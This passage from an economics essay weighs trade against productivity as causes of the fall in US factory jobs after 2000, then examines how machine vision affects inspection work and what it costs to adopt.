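*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) poses a more serious challenge to those estimates. It examines what happened inside companies, using confidential census data that link every private workplace outside farming to its owner. Like earlier research, it finds that places exposed to Chinese imports lost factory jobs between 1997 and 2007, but it also finds that on average these places gained enough service jobs to make up for the loss.

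About 40 per cent of the loss of manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity to something like research, management or wholesaling. The census assigns each workplace, with all its employees, to one industry. Suppose a plant has 60 people making lamps and 50 designing and distributing them. The company moves 20 of the production jobs to China, so 40 people make lamps and 50 do other work. If the census now classifies the plant as a wholesaler, manufacturing loses 110 jobs in the statistics, although only 20 people have lost theirs.

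The plants that switched did cut jobs on average, so at least part of the 40 per cent reflects real job losses. Pierce and Schott avoided the problem of reclassification by excluding every plant that the census had ever classified outside manufacturing, and they still found a large relative fall in employment.

Most of the manufacturing losses that Bloom and colleagues attribute to China were at companies that were also adding service jobs, though not necessarily in the same town. Only about a quarter of the new service jobs were at companies that were cutting manufacturing. Plants switched from manufacturing to services almost exclusively in areas with many college graduates, such as large cities and much of the West Coast, and total employment there rose as a result. In much of the South and Midwest, new service jobs barely replaced the lost factory jobs.

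Bloom and his co-authors say their findings on service jobs differ from those of the earlier studies because of differences in measurement. They use a newer system for classifying industries, compare Chinese imports with the size of the American market instead of the number of workers, and start in 1997 instead of 2000. They do not claim that the older choices were wrong. The effect on service employment is therefore uncertain, but both sets of results show a substantial loss of manufacturing jobs.

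The census data also suggest that factories closed partly for reasons other than Chinese competition. Company closures, minus new openings, account for about two thirds of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 1997 and 2007, but only a quarter of the losses that Bloom and colleagues link to Chinese imports.

### Temporary and agency staff

Manufacturers' growing use of staffing agencies may also lead the official count to overstate somewhat the long decline in factory employment. Dey, Houseman and Polivka examined this possibility in 2012. Pierce and Schott report that manufacturers used more agency staff during the 2000s, but that the increase does not account for the steep fall in factory employment after 2000.

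Some people who lost factory jobs went to work for temporary agencies, which may have sent some of them back to factories. In an earlier study of the same tariff change, *Trade Liberalization and Labor-Market Gains* (2023), Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo found that factory workers in counties exposed to Chinese competition were especially likely to move into low-skilled services such as shops and temporary-work agencies. These workers were also more likely to earn less after seven years, even before adjusting for inflation.

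### Places and workers after 2010

Growth in Chinese imports slowed around 2010, but places more exposed to them kept losing factory jobs relative to others. Autor and colleagues (2025) used census and payroll records to follow places and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table compares a commuting zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher with an otherwise similar zone. The job figures are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

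| Effect of higher exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work (percentage points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

The exposed zones had more than replaced their lost jobs by 2019, but a smaller share of their people were working because the population had grown faster than employment. Many of the new workers were immigrants or American-born Hispanics, and a large number had been too young to work in 2000. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. All of the relative job growth was in industries that pay less than average for similar workers.

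Manufacturing workers did not share fully in this recovery. Ten years after the start of the period, workers who had been in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job if they lived in a more exposed zone. By 2019 most of this gap had closed, but those in more exposed zones were still less likely to work in well-paid industries. Workers who had started on low pay did worst.

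Factory workers in the more exposed zones also moved less than workers elsewhere. In 2019 they were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be working in another zone and 2.5 points more likely to be working outside manufacturing in the same zone. Economists usually expect people to leave a place that loses its jobs, but Autor and colleagues conclude that their results favour economic models in which people move less between places and can remain out of work for a long time.

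These relative effects suggest that imports can affect employment long after they stop rising. Part of the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs since 2010 may therefore be a delayed result of earlier trade, even though imports from China have since shrunk relative to American output.

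## Dividing the job losses among the causes

Trade caused between 13 and 67 per cent of the factory job losses after 2000, according to published estimates. Better data would narrow this range only a little, because much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without trade or without productivity growth, which nobody can observe.

### Output growth minus productivity growth

If average working time does not change, then approximately

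job growth = output growth − productivity growth

The equation is true by definition, so it fits any fall in employment, whatever the cause. Gordon and Ryu's price-adjusted figures give the following growth rates, in per cent a year:

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Output per hour | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Labour | 0.0 | −4.0 |

Factories employed 17.3 million people in 2000 and about 11.5 million in 2010, a loss of about 5.8 million jobs. To work out how much of this loss was due to productivity, an economist could estimate how many people factories would have employed if productivity had not grown and output had been unchanged from its actual level. Or the economist could estimate employment if output had kept growing at its earlier pace while productivity grew as it did.

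| Assumption for 2000–10 | Factory jobs in 2010 | Difference from the actual number |
|---|---|---|
| No productivity growth, actual output | 19.1 million | 7.6 million |
| Output growth of 4.7% a year, actual productivity growth | 16.8 million | 5.3 million |

The share of job losses attributed to each cause depends on the comparison used. Productivity growth accounts for more than the entire loss when actual employment is compared with what it would have been had productivity stayed fixed, but lost output accounts for about nine tenths of the loss when the comparison assumes that output kept growing at its earlier pace.

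Both calculations are correct, but for different questions. Productivity growth explains how factories made slightly more in 2010 than in 2000 with a third fewer people, but it doesn't explain why employment collapsed only after 2000, since productivity had grown almost as fast before then.

Imports may not explain all of the lost output, however. The decade ended just after a deep recession, and demand for goods may have slowed for other reasons. The end of the computer boom is a less likely explanation, because output growth excluding the computer industry still fell from 3.0 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent.

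The result also depends on how one measures output. Gordon and Ryu use gross output. Real value added, as measured by BEA, grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, only a little less than the 3.8 per cent of 1987–2000, while factory jobs fell by about 3.1 per cent a year. On this measure, output per worker grew by about 6.4 per cent a year, up from 3.9 per cent, and faster productivity growth accounts for more than four fifths of the change in job growth between the two periods. Stopping in 2007 has the advantage of leaving out the recession. But value added is the measure that offshoring bias inflates, so the truth probably lies between these results.

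### Hicks and Devaraj's estimate

The best-known split is in Hicks and Devaraj's *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), a short report from Ball State University. They start from a similar equation but divide output into what Americans buy, what they import and what they export. Of the 5.6 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, they attribute 87.8 per cent to productivity and 13.4 per cent, or about 750,000 jobs, to trade. Growing demand at home offset 1.2 per cent of the losses.

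To illustrate the role of productivity, Hicks and Devaraj calculate that making 2010's output at 2000's productivity would have taken about 20.3 million workers instead of 12.1 million. They warn that the difference of 8.2 million is not a count of jobs lost to productivity, because goods would have cost more without the productivity growth and people would have bought fewer of them.

In the ITIF report *Trade vs. Productivity*, Nager (2017) applies the same method to the 1990s. By this method, productivity growth eliminated around 8.5 million jobs in a decade when factory employment fell by only 3 per cent. The result is nearly the same for the 2000s, when factory employment collapsed, so the method cannot explain why the two decades differed.

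The economist Douglas Campbell (2017) makes a related criticism. He calculates that without productivity growth, factory employment would have risen by 60 per cent between 1987 and 2000, or 3.7 per cent a year. The figures in Hicks and Devaraj's *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America* imply a rise of only 14 per cent between 2000 and 2010, or 1.3 per cent a year. Hicks and Devaraj cannot explain this slowdown because their analysis starts in 2000.

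The computer and electronics industry also distorts the total. According to Hicks and Devaraj, its output per worker rose by 350 per cent, so at 2000 productivity it would have needed 5.0 million workers in 2010, nearly three times as many as it had in 2000. The industry accounts for 48 per cent of the 8.2 million total. At 2000 productivity, the other industries together would have needed about 15 million workers to produce their 2010 output, fewer than the 15.9 million they employed in 2000. Without productivity growth, these industries would therefore still have lost jobs, but only about a fifth as many as they did.

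The results for single industries are harder to defend. Furniture makers raised output per worker by 5.6 per cent over the decade, while their employment fell from about 719,000 to 392,000. At 2000 productivity, they would have needed only 22,000 more workers than they had in 2010 to make that year's output. Hicks and Devaraj nevertheless attribute 81 per cent of the 328,000 lost jobs to productivity. Makers of fabricated metal products raised output per worker by 8.9 per cent, and they attribute 98 per cent of that industry's losses to productivity. In each industry the trade, productivity and demand shares add up to 100 per cent, so the productivity share may be just the remainder after the other two are subtracted.

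Even a careful version of this accounting would count some of the effects of trade as productivity growth. In the earlier example, two factories each make 100 chairs a day, and imports close the one with 20 workers and leave the one with 10. Making the remaining 100 chairs at the industry's old average productivity would take 15 workers, so the equation attributes 15 of the 20 lost jobs to lost output and 5 to productivity growth, although neither factory became more productive. Hicks and Devaraj try to correct for offshoring bias by subtracting the growth of purchased materials from productivity, but in most industries the correction is very small.

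Their estimate of 750,000 jobs lost to trade is more plausible than their assumption that productivity removed nearly all the rest. Economists comparing places and industries have reached estimates of the same order of magnitude for Chinese imports alone. *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls productivity the main cause.

### Higher estimates of trade's share

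Nager cites two much larger estimates of the role of trade. Will Kimball and Robert Scott attribute 2.4 million of the factory jobs lost between 2001 and 2013, or 55 per cent, to the growing trade deficit with China. ITIF earlier attributed 67 per cent of the losses in the 2000s to trade with all countries.

Nager argues that economists should compare productivity growth in factories with productivity growth elsewhere, instead of with zero. If all industries become more productive at the same rate, incomes rise and people can afford more of everything, so manufacturing's share of jobs need not fall. On Nager's figures, output per hour rose in the 2000s by 55 per cent in manufacturing and 32 per cent in the whole economy. Manufacturing's lead was slightly larger in the 1990s, when factories lost less than a tenth as many jobs as in the 2000s.

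By this comparison, productivity played a smaller but still important role. If lower relative prices did not lead customers to buy more, and total employment was flat, as it roughly was in the 2000s, a lead of that size would have removed about 15 per cent of factory jobs. That is 2.6 million jobs, a little under half of the actual loss.

Another approach is to convert the trade deficit into jobs. If a country imports $100 billion more in manufactured goods than it exports in a year, and a factory worker adds $100,000 of value a year, the deficit is equivalent to a million jobs. Robert Lawrence and Lawrence Edwards estimated that the American deficit was equivalent to 3.3 million factory jobs in 2000 and 2.7 million in 2010, with the number falling because each worker produced more. By that measure, trade did not contribute to the decade's job losses.

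But in later years the deficit's job equivalent is a poor guide to what caused changes in factory employment, because the two moved in the same direction. The job equivalent fell when factory employment collapsed, then rose, by Lawrence's estimates, from 2.5 million in 2010 to 3.5 million in 2016, while factories were hiring.

### The straight-line trend

Lawrence has a different argument for productivity that doesn't require dividing up the losses of a single decade. He fits a straight line to manufacturing's share of employment from 1960 to 1980 and extends it to 2010, where it almost exactly matches the actual share. The line uses only data from before China's rise and the trade agreements of the 1990s. Lawrence concludes that the forces at work before 1980, mainly faster productivity growth in factories and limited demand for goods, continued to dominate.

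Nager objects that a straight line must eventually reach zero, which he expects by 2030. If steady productivity growth is causing the decline, the share should fall by a constant percentage each year, not by a constant number of points. The model of limited demand gives nearly the same result, because when productivity grows faster in factories than in services by a steady margin, the number of factory jobs per service job falls by a constant percentage each year.

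The choice makes a large difference. The table extends both kinds of trend from the actual shares in 1960 (28.4 per cent) and 1980 (20.7 per cent).

| Manufacturing's share of jobs | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Constant percentage decline | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Actual | about 9% | 8.0% |

Measured against a straight-line trend, manufacturing's share of employment did nothing unusual before 2010. If the trend is instead a constant percentage decline, the share in 2010 was about four percentage points below it. That gap equals more than 5 million jobs, or nearly all the manufacturing jobs lost that decade.

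Lawrence replies that the straight line fits the data much better than the curve. It does up to 2010, but he acknowledges that it stopped fitting soon afterwards. By 2026 its prediction was too low by five percentage points, or about 8 million jobs. One accurate prediction is weak evidence for a trend that has no theory behind its shape and that later failed.

A second difficulty is that the number of factory jobs can start to fall even when their share of all jobs is declining no faster than before. In an economy with 90 million jobs, a fifth of them in factories, employment growth of 2 per cent a year adds about 360,000 factory jobs a year if the share stays the same. If the share falls by 0.4 percentage points a year, it removes about as many, so the number does not change. In an economy with 130 million jobs and no employment growth, the same fall in the share removes 520,000 factory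 jobs a year, or more than 5 million in a decade.

This is close to what happened after 2000, and Lawrence accepts that the fall in the number of jobs was unusual. But he argues that it was predictable, because the past relationship between job growth in factories and in the rest of the economy accounts almost perfectly for the losses of 2000–10. Nager responds that employment elsewhere stagnated partly because factories were closing, which reduced their suppliers' sales and left former factory workers with less to spend. If Nager is right, Lawrence's calculation explains the factory job losses by something they helped cause.

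### Countries with trade surpluses

Manufacturing's share of employment has fallen in every industrial country that Lawrence examines. Between 1973 and 2010 it fell by an average of 0.40 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.39 points across the whole group. It fell even in Germany, Japan and Italy, which had average surpluses in manufactured goods of 7.6, 6.2 and 4.2 per cent of GDP, although these countries kept a larger share of their workers in manufacturing than the others did.

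This is good evidence that manufacturing's share of jobs can decline for a long time without a trade deficit, but weaker evidence about how much trade contributed to the decline in the United States. A large surplus supports many factory jobs, but it adds new ones only if it grows faster than productivity. Germany could therefore have run a surplus every year and still lost factory jobs to productivity growth, while the United States lost them to both productivity growth and imports.

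Measured as a percentage of its starting level, the American share also fell somewhat faster, by 2.4 per cent a year against an average of 2.0 per cent. If it had fallen at the average rate over the 37 years, the United States would have had nearly 2 million more factory jobs in 2010. The calculation is rough, and trade may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that trade could have had a substantial effect.

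Averages over nearly four decades also cannot show whether something changed around 2000. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2012), an early version of Pierce and Schott's study of the tariff change, reports that employment trends differed between the United States and the European Union. A sudden American loss is compatible with a long-run trend shared by other countries. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, whom Nager quotes as an example of the opposing view, said that automation had mattered much more than trade "over the long haul". His claim could hold for the seventy years since 1950 but not for the decade after 2000.

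### Causes that depend on each other

Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found evidence in firm and plant data for both trade and technology as causes of the job losses, but stressed that it would be difficult to divide the total between them.

Dividing the job losses among the causes is difficult partly because imports can prompt a plant to automate. For example, a factory with 100 workers might have no reason to buy new machines until cheap imports arrive. The machines let each worker produce 50% more, and the factory then keeps most of its sales by lowering its prices.

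| | Output | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the imports | 100 | 100 |
| After the imports, without new machines | 50 | 50 |
| After the imports, with new machines | 90 | 60 |

The factory has lost 40 jobs. Without imports it would have lost none, so imports are responsible for all 40. Without the machines it would have lost 50, so the machines saved 10 jobs. The equation at the start of this section gives a third answer. Output of 90 would have taken 90 workers at the old productivity, so the equation attributes 10 of the lost jobs to lower output and 30 to higher productivity. An economist with perfect data on this factory could defend any of the three answers.

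Pierce and Schott found that surviving American plants used more capital per worker after the tariff change, which suggests that imports sometimes change the technology plants use. A regression that estimates the effect of imports while holding technology constant would leave out the jobs lost in this way.

Economists can still measure the effect of a single change fairly well, such as the spread of robots or the growth of Chinese exports. The larger estimate for robots is about 270,000 factory jobs lost between 1990 and 2007. The estimate for Chinese imports that includes effects on suppliers is 985,000 between 1999 and 2011. The periods differ, but the two estimates add up to less than a quarter of the 5.8 million jobs that factories lost between 2000 and 2010.

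Lawrence notes that Chinese imports account for less than a fifth of the estimated losses and treats this as support for the productivity explanation. But the remainder includes much more than productivity. China supplied just over half of the growth in imports relative to manufacturing output in the 2000s. If other imports displaced as many jobs for their size, all imports would have eliminated about 1.8 million jobs, or roughly a third of the total. The recession and forms of automation that nobody has counted also eliminated jobs.

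### Factory jobs since 2010

Manufacturing productivity stopped growing after 2010, which makes it possible to test whether fast productivity growth had been removing factory jobs. If it had, the losses should have slowed or ended.

Factory employment rose between 2010 and 2025 while output per worker fell by about 4 per cent, according to the BLS figures in Long's *US Manufacturing Employment Is Growing Faster Than Output* (2026). If output per worker had instead grown by 3.3 per cent a year, as official output per hour did from 1987 to 2010, factories could have made their 2025 output with about 7.4 million workers, some 5 million fewer than they employed. They would probably have sold more if productivity had grown that fast, so the figure overstates how many jobs weak productivity growth preserved, but it suggests that the effect was large.

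The decline also slowed abroad. In the industrial countries that Lawrence compares, manufacturing's share of employment fell each year between 2010 and 2016 by an average of 35 per cent of its average annual fall between 1973 and 2010. Consumers in nine of these countries had been shifting their spending away from goods by 0.56 per cent a year since 1995, but between 2010 and 2014 the shift stopped and slightly reversed.

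Lawrence uses spending to check whether the productivity slowdown was real. Buyers respond to the quality they get, even if statisticians miss it. If factories had been improving their products or cutting their costs as quickly as before, and demand for goods was still limited, the share of spending on goods should have kept falling. In the United States, that share hardly changed between 2008 and 2016.

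However, import growth slowed in the same period, which makes the test less decisive. Gordon and Ryu's figures show that imports rose from 28 per cent of domestic manufacturing output in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2010 and 45 per cent in 2023. The average annual increase fell by about half after 2010, from 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points, and imports from China fell relative to output. An economist who blamed trade for the earlier job losses would also have expected the losses to slow.

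The slower growth of imports may even have contributed to the productivity slowdown. With fewer weak plants closing because of imports, the average productivity of the remaining plants would have lost one source of growth. According to research that Gordon and Ryu cite, rehiring after the excessive layoffs of 2008–09 also lowered measured productivity growth while raising employment. In both cases productivity and jobs move in opposite directions, as Lawrence predicts, but neither case involves a change in technology.

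The cause of the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs is clearer in this period. Productivity grew more slowly in factories than elsewhere, which should have raised the share, but slow growth in factory output more than offset this. This is the reverse of the usual automation argument, in which output keeps pace and productivity growth reduces the number of jobs. The number of robots per factory worker was also rising quickly at the time.

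### Tariffs and the recovery of 2026

President Trump raised tariffs on most imports in 2025, partly to bring factory jobs back. Factory employment nevertheless fell to a low of 12.58 million that December. By November 2026 it had risen by 117,000, according to *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026), a report of the BLS figures in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components added 3,000 of the 13,000 jobs gained in November. Smith reports a gain of 14,000 in durable goods, so makers of nondurables must have lost about 1,000.

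An increase of 117,000 jobs is less than 1 per cent of factory employment and about 2 per cent of the jobs that factories lost between 2000 and 2010. It is too small and too recent to show how many of the earlier losses were due to trade. Tariffs also protect factories that compete with imports but raise costs for those that use imported steel or parts. Even a clear recovery would not prove that imports had caused the original losses, because a company that brings production back may build a highly automated plant.

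Other data raise doubts about whether there has been much of a recovery. *Manufacturing Employment Recovery Delayed?* (Chinn 2026) finds that factory employment was falling in the unemployment-insurance records that BLS uses to correct its monthly survey, while the survey showed it rising. Those records are available only up to March 2026. *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn 2026) shows that manufacturing employment is essentially flat in the estimates that the payroll company ADP bases on the businesses it serves.

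Chinn points out that even the official figures show very little recovery among production and non-supervisory workers. Most of the additional jobs must therefore have gone to managers, supervisors and other staff. This shift began well before the tariffs. Between 2015 and 2025, manufacturers shed 244,000 production jobs and added 358,000 in management and business, according to Labor Department figures in International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026). Automating production lines would produce this pattern, but so would moving production abroad while keeping offices at home.

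## Machine vision and factory work

According to the automation argument, new machines will remove factory jobs as older ones supposedly did. Machine vision is a good test of this forecast because it can replace product inspectors, but it can also do checks that nobody did before.

A bottling plant with machine vision might use one camera to inspect each cap for cracks, another to measure the level of the liquid, a third to read the date code and identify the batch, and a fourth to locate the finished bottles so that a robot can pack them.

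### From written rules to general models

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point, or pixel. For decades engineers wrote rules for interpreting these numbers by hand. If a camera has 2,000 pixels across a view 100 millimetres wide, each pixel covers 0.05 millimetres. To measure a drilled hole, the software finds the two edges where brightness changes sharply and counts the pixels between them. A count of 400 means the hole is 20 millimetres wide.

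Rules like this are fast and easy to check, and factories still use them for measurement. They work badly when the lighting changes or when a defect has no fixed shape. For example, it is very hard to write a rule that distinguishes a scratch on brushed metal from the brush marks.

Engineers can train a neural network to detect defects without writing a rule that defines them. They collect images that people have labelled as good or defective, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. According to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), machine vision began to outperform people in 2015, when its error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell to 5 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for the average person. But ImageNet contains everyday objects. A factory needs pictures of its own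 defects to train a network, and these are scarce when the factory is well run.

General models, often called foundation models, reduce that problem because they have already learned from very large collections of images. A manufacturer can adapt one with fewer of its own pictures, a step called fine-tuning. With the newest models, an engineer can also describe a defect in writing and show a few examples. A large model may be too slow or too expensive to run on the line itself, since a plant that fills 600 bottles a minute has a tenth of a second for each. The plant might instead use the large model to label images and then train a small, fast network on them.

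### What an inspector does

O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, describes inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers as workers who check materials and products for defects, wear and deviations from specifications, sometimes with precision instruments or complex test equipment. A camera system can take over some of these tasks much more easily than others.

| Task | What a camera system can do |
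|---|---|
| Look for visible defects | Most of the work, if it has suitable lighting and enough examples |
| Measure dimensions | Most visible dimensions, but not the inside of a part |
| Sort good parts from bad | The decision, though a machine or a person must still move the part |
| Weigh samples or test strength and electrical function | Little, because these need other instruments |
| Find out why defects occur | Part of the work, by showing when and where they began |
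| Decide whether to stop the line or accept a doubtful batch | Little, unless managers have set a clear rule in advance |

Even on visible defects, a good system may leave some inspection work for people. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. If the system catches 98 per cent of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones, it rejects 98 bad parts and 198 good ones. About two thirds of the rejects are good parts, so the factory may want a person to check them again. That person would examine 296 parts a day instead of 10,000, so the factory would need far fewer hours of inspection.

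The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of inspectors, testers and sorters to stay almost flat, at 598,000 in 2024 and 598,100 in 2034, according to a job-outlook page also titled *Inspectors, Testers, Sorters, Samplers, and Weighers*. Median pay is $47,460 a year. The previous projection, for 2023 to 2033, was a 3 per cent decline, according to My Future's *Inspectors, Testers, Sorters, Samplers, and Weighers*. Both projections are informed guesses because the technology is changing quickly, so the small upward revision is weak evidence that inspectors' jobs are safe.

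The Bureau also expects 69,900 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation, which is nearly 12 per cent of the inspection workforce. If machine vision allowed employers to stop filling these openings, the number of inspectors could halve in less than six years without any layoffs.

The number of inspectors in the country, including those who work outside factories, equals 4.7 per cent of factory employment. Even eliminating the whole occupation would remove only about a tenth as many jobs as factories lost between 2000 and 2010. Machine vision could have a larger effect than this, because many assemblers, packers and machine operators also inspect things, and because robots with cameras can do other kinds of work.

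### What a system cost in 2024

Whether a camera can do a task and whether a company would pay for it are different questions. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much of the work that machine vision could do was worth automating at the prices of the time. They identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, from checking products on an assembly line to reading medical scans, and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate it had to be. They then compared two costs over five years:

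cost of the system = building it + data and training + maintenance, retraining and running costs

cost of people = pay and benefits × share of working time spent on the task × number of workers

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the system would perform as well as the people it replaced, so the company decides on cost alone and automates if the system costs less than they do.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6 per cent of a baker's duties, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. In their main estimate, the system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. With future costs and savings discounted at 5 per cent a year, it would cost about $2.9 million over five years, before data and computing, and save about $65,000 in wages.

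Even if the system were free, it would not necessarily remove a job. Six per cent of five bakers' time is less than a third of one baker's time. The bakery might use the time saved to produce a little more bread, or put off hiring a sixth baker. Forecasts that add up automatable tasks across the economy and convert the total into lost jobs do not account for this.

Svanberg and colleagues found that automation was worthwhile for visual tasks accounting for only 23 per cent of the wages businesses paid for such work. Visual tasks made up 1.6 per cent of all pay, so those worth automating made up 0.4 per cent of all pay. The main obstacle was that most firms were too small, and even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

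At median pay plus benefits, an inspector costs an employer about $69,000 a year, or $313,000 over five years after discounting. The $2.9 million system would therefore have to replace more than nine full-time inspectors to pay for itself through savings on wages alone. Svanberg and colleagues also considered a "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing and a small engineering team, which would cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. It would pay for itself by replacing between two and three inspectors. Even at that price, only 49 per cent of the pay for visual tasks went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate.

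The $1,765,000 estimate is one of the weaker parts of the model because it comes from a single project, which used similar technology to predict trends in data and did not involve cameras. But the main result does not depend heavily on it. No single cost change tested, including cutting engineering costs by four fifths, raised the share worth automating above 33 per cent.

Sharing a system has a much larger effect. If one system could do each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88 per cent of the pay for visual work would have been worth automating. A supplier that sold the same $2.9 million ingredient checker to 100 bakeries could recover its cost at about $29,000 from each, less than the $65,000 that each would save. Cameras, installation and sales would add to the price. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers would reach this scale quickly, because companies are slow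 to change and many do not want to share images of their products.

For these reasons, they expected adoption to be gradual. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by some of the same researchers, describes a first wave of automation where systems are already cost-effective, followed by a slower phase that depends on large cost reductions or new ways of selling the technology.

### Cheaper systems and partial automation

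The 2024 estimates used wages from 2022 and computing prices from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if the cost of systems halved every year, half of visual tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10 per cent a year, that would not happen before 2042. Computing has become cheaper at a fairly steady rate, but engineers' time and labelled data will not necessarily become cheaper at the same rate.

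General models could reduce both of these costs. If a model can recognise a defect without fine-tuning, the manufacturer mainly pays for cameras, installation and a small amount of engineering, which is close to the bare-bones case. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would become common, partly because they expected progress in foundation models to slow down, but it has not. Their other reason still applies to companies such as one in their case studies, which wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. No outside model is likely to have seen enough of those parts to name them all.

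Their 2024 model also assumed that a system either replaces a person at a task or has no use. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and allows a company to automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to buy a fairly good system and keep people for the doubtful cases, as in the line with 296 rejects.

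They measure the labour saved by how much uncertainty the system removes:

share of labour saved = uncertainty the system removes ÷ uncertainty the task requires someone to remove

If a part is equally likely to be good or bad, an inspector starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. If the factory can accept 0.1 bits of uncertainty after inspection, the inspection has to remove 0.9 bits. A system that leaves 0.28 bits has removed 0.72, which is 80 per cent of the 0.9 required, so it saves 80 per cent of the inspection labour.

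Li and colleagues estimate that a small system saves 80 per cent of the labour in a task with two possible answers, and a medium-sized one 91 per cent. For a task with 500 possible answers, such as identifying parts from a catalogue, the savings are 35 and 75 per cent. This favours automation in factories, where they say the vast majority of visual tasks only require deciding whether a defect is present.

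| Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating (Li and colleagues) | Total | Through full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Each company builds its own system | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Companies in an industry group share a system | 96.7% | – |
| The whole economy shares a system | 99.6% | 95.8% |

The first figure is lower than the 23 per cent of 2024, but the two models estimate costs and labour savings differently, so the drop does not mean that machine vision became less attractive. The gap between 10.8 and 96.7 per cent suggests that adoption depends less on what cameras can recognise than on whether suppliers can sell one system to many factories. General models should make that easier, because a supplier no longer has to start again for each customer.

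Both models calculate what would minimise costs, but companies often do something else. The industry figure in particular assumes that one system works equally well in every company that does the same task, which is doubtful where products, lighting and standards differ. Even if companies across the whole economy shared systems, machine vision could profitably take over work that accounts for less than 4 per cent of all pay.

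### How many factories use it

No recent official survey gives a separate figure for machine vision in American factories, but several cover artificial intelligence more broadly. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, used a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms in all industries. Fewer than 6 per cent used any of five technologies, including machine vision, but most very large firms used at least one, so the users together employed just over 18 per cent of workers.

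*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a later survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used some form of AI in 2021, including AI inside software for sales forecasts or maintenance schedules. Counting only technologies such as machine vision and speech recognition, the share was 13 per cent, and most of these plants used them in only a small part of production. About 43 per cent of plant managers gave cost as a barrier, 28 per cent had trouble finding a use for AI, and only 9 per cent mentioned employees' attitudes.

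The most recent figures come from another Census Bureau survey. Digit Software's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* uses the survey's results to show that the share of manufacturers using AI in any part of the business rose from 1.8 per cent in September 2023 to 13.9 per cent in February 2026. The 2023 figure is far below the one for 2021, probably because the questions and the mix of businesses were different rather than because AI use fell. A company that uses a chatbot to write emails counts as a user, so the rise since 2023 is weak evidence of greater use of cameras on production lines.

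### Early losses among adopters

In the 2021 survey, plants that used more AI were less productive. McElheran and colleagues combine each plant's uses of AI into an index and find that total factor productivity was 1.33 per cent lower at plants one standard deviation higher on the index, after adjusting for size, industry, management and other technology. This conflicts with the first step of the usual automation argument, that AI raises productivity as soon as factories install it.

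McElheran and colleagues also estimate that plants that adopted AI only because they had the necessary expertise lost about 44 per cent of their productivity. These plants make up roughly 3 per cent of the sample, and many had little digital data to work with. The estimate assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only by encouraging the use of AI, and the researchers warn against applying it to manufacturers in general. Following the same businesses from 2012 to 2017 gives a loss of about 2 per cent, which is probably closer to a typical case.

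The losses seem to come from reorganising production. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods between stages of production, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest losses. Many of them abandoned routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with line workers, and this accounts for about half of their loss. A plant that replaces inspectors with cameras may find more defects, but it can still end up worse off if the inspectors also noticed what caused them.

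The pattern later reversed for the firms that survived. Greater use of AI in 2017 was associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent over the next four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. McElheran and colleagues call this a J-curve, a dip followed by a rise. This finding does not show that AI creates factory jobs overall, since growing firms may have taken sales from others, and firms that closed are missing from the comparison. The survey also covers many kinds of AI and ends before general models reached factories, so the dip could be shorter for a camera system that needs little training.

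In the short run, then, adopters cut jobs without becoming more productive. Their costs did not fall, so they could not cut prices to win the extra orders that might have brought those jobs back.

### Humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz

The newest systems use images to control movement as well as to judge products. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot's arms and hands.

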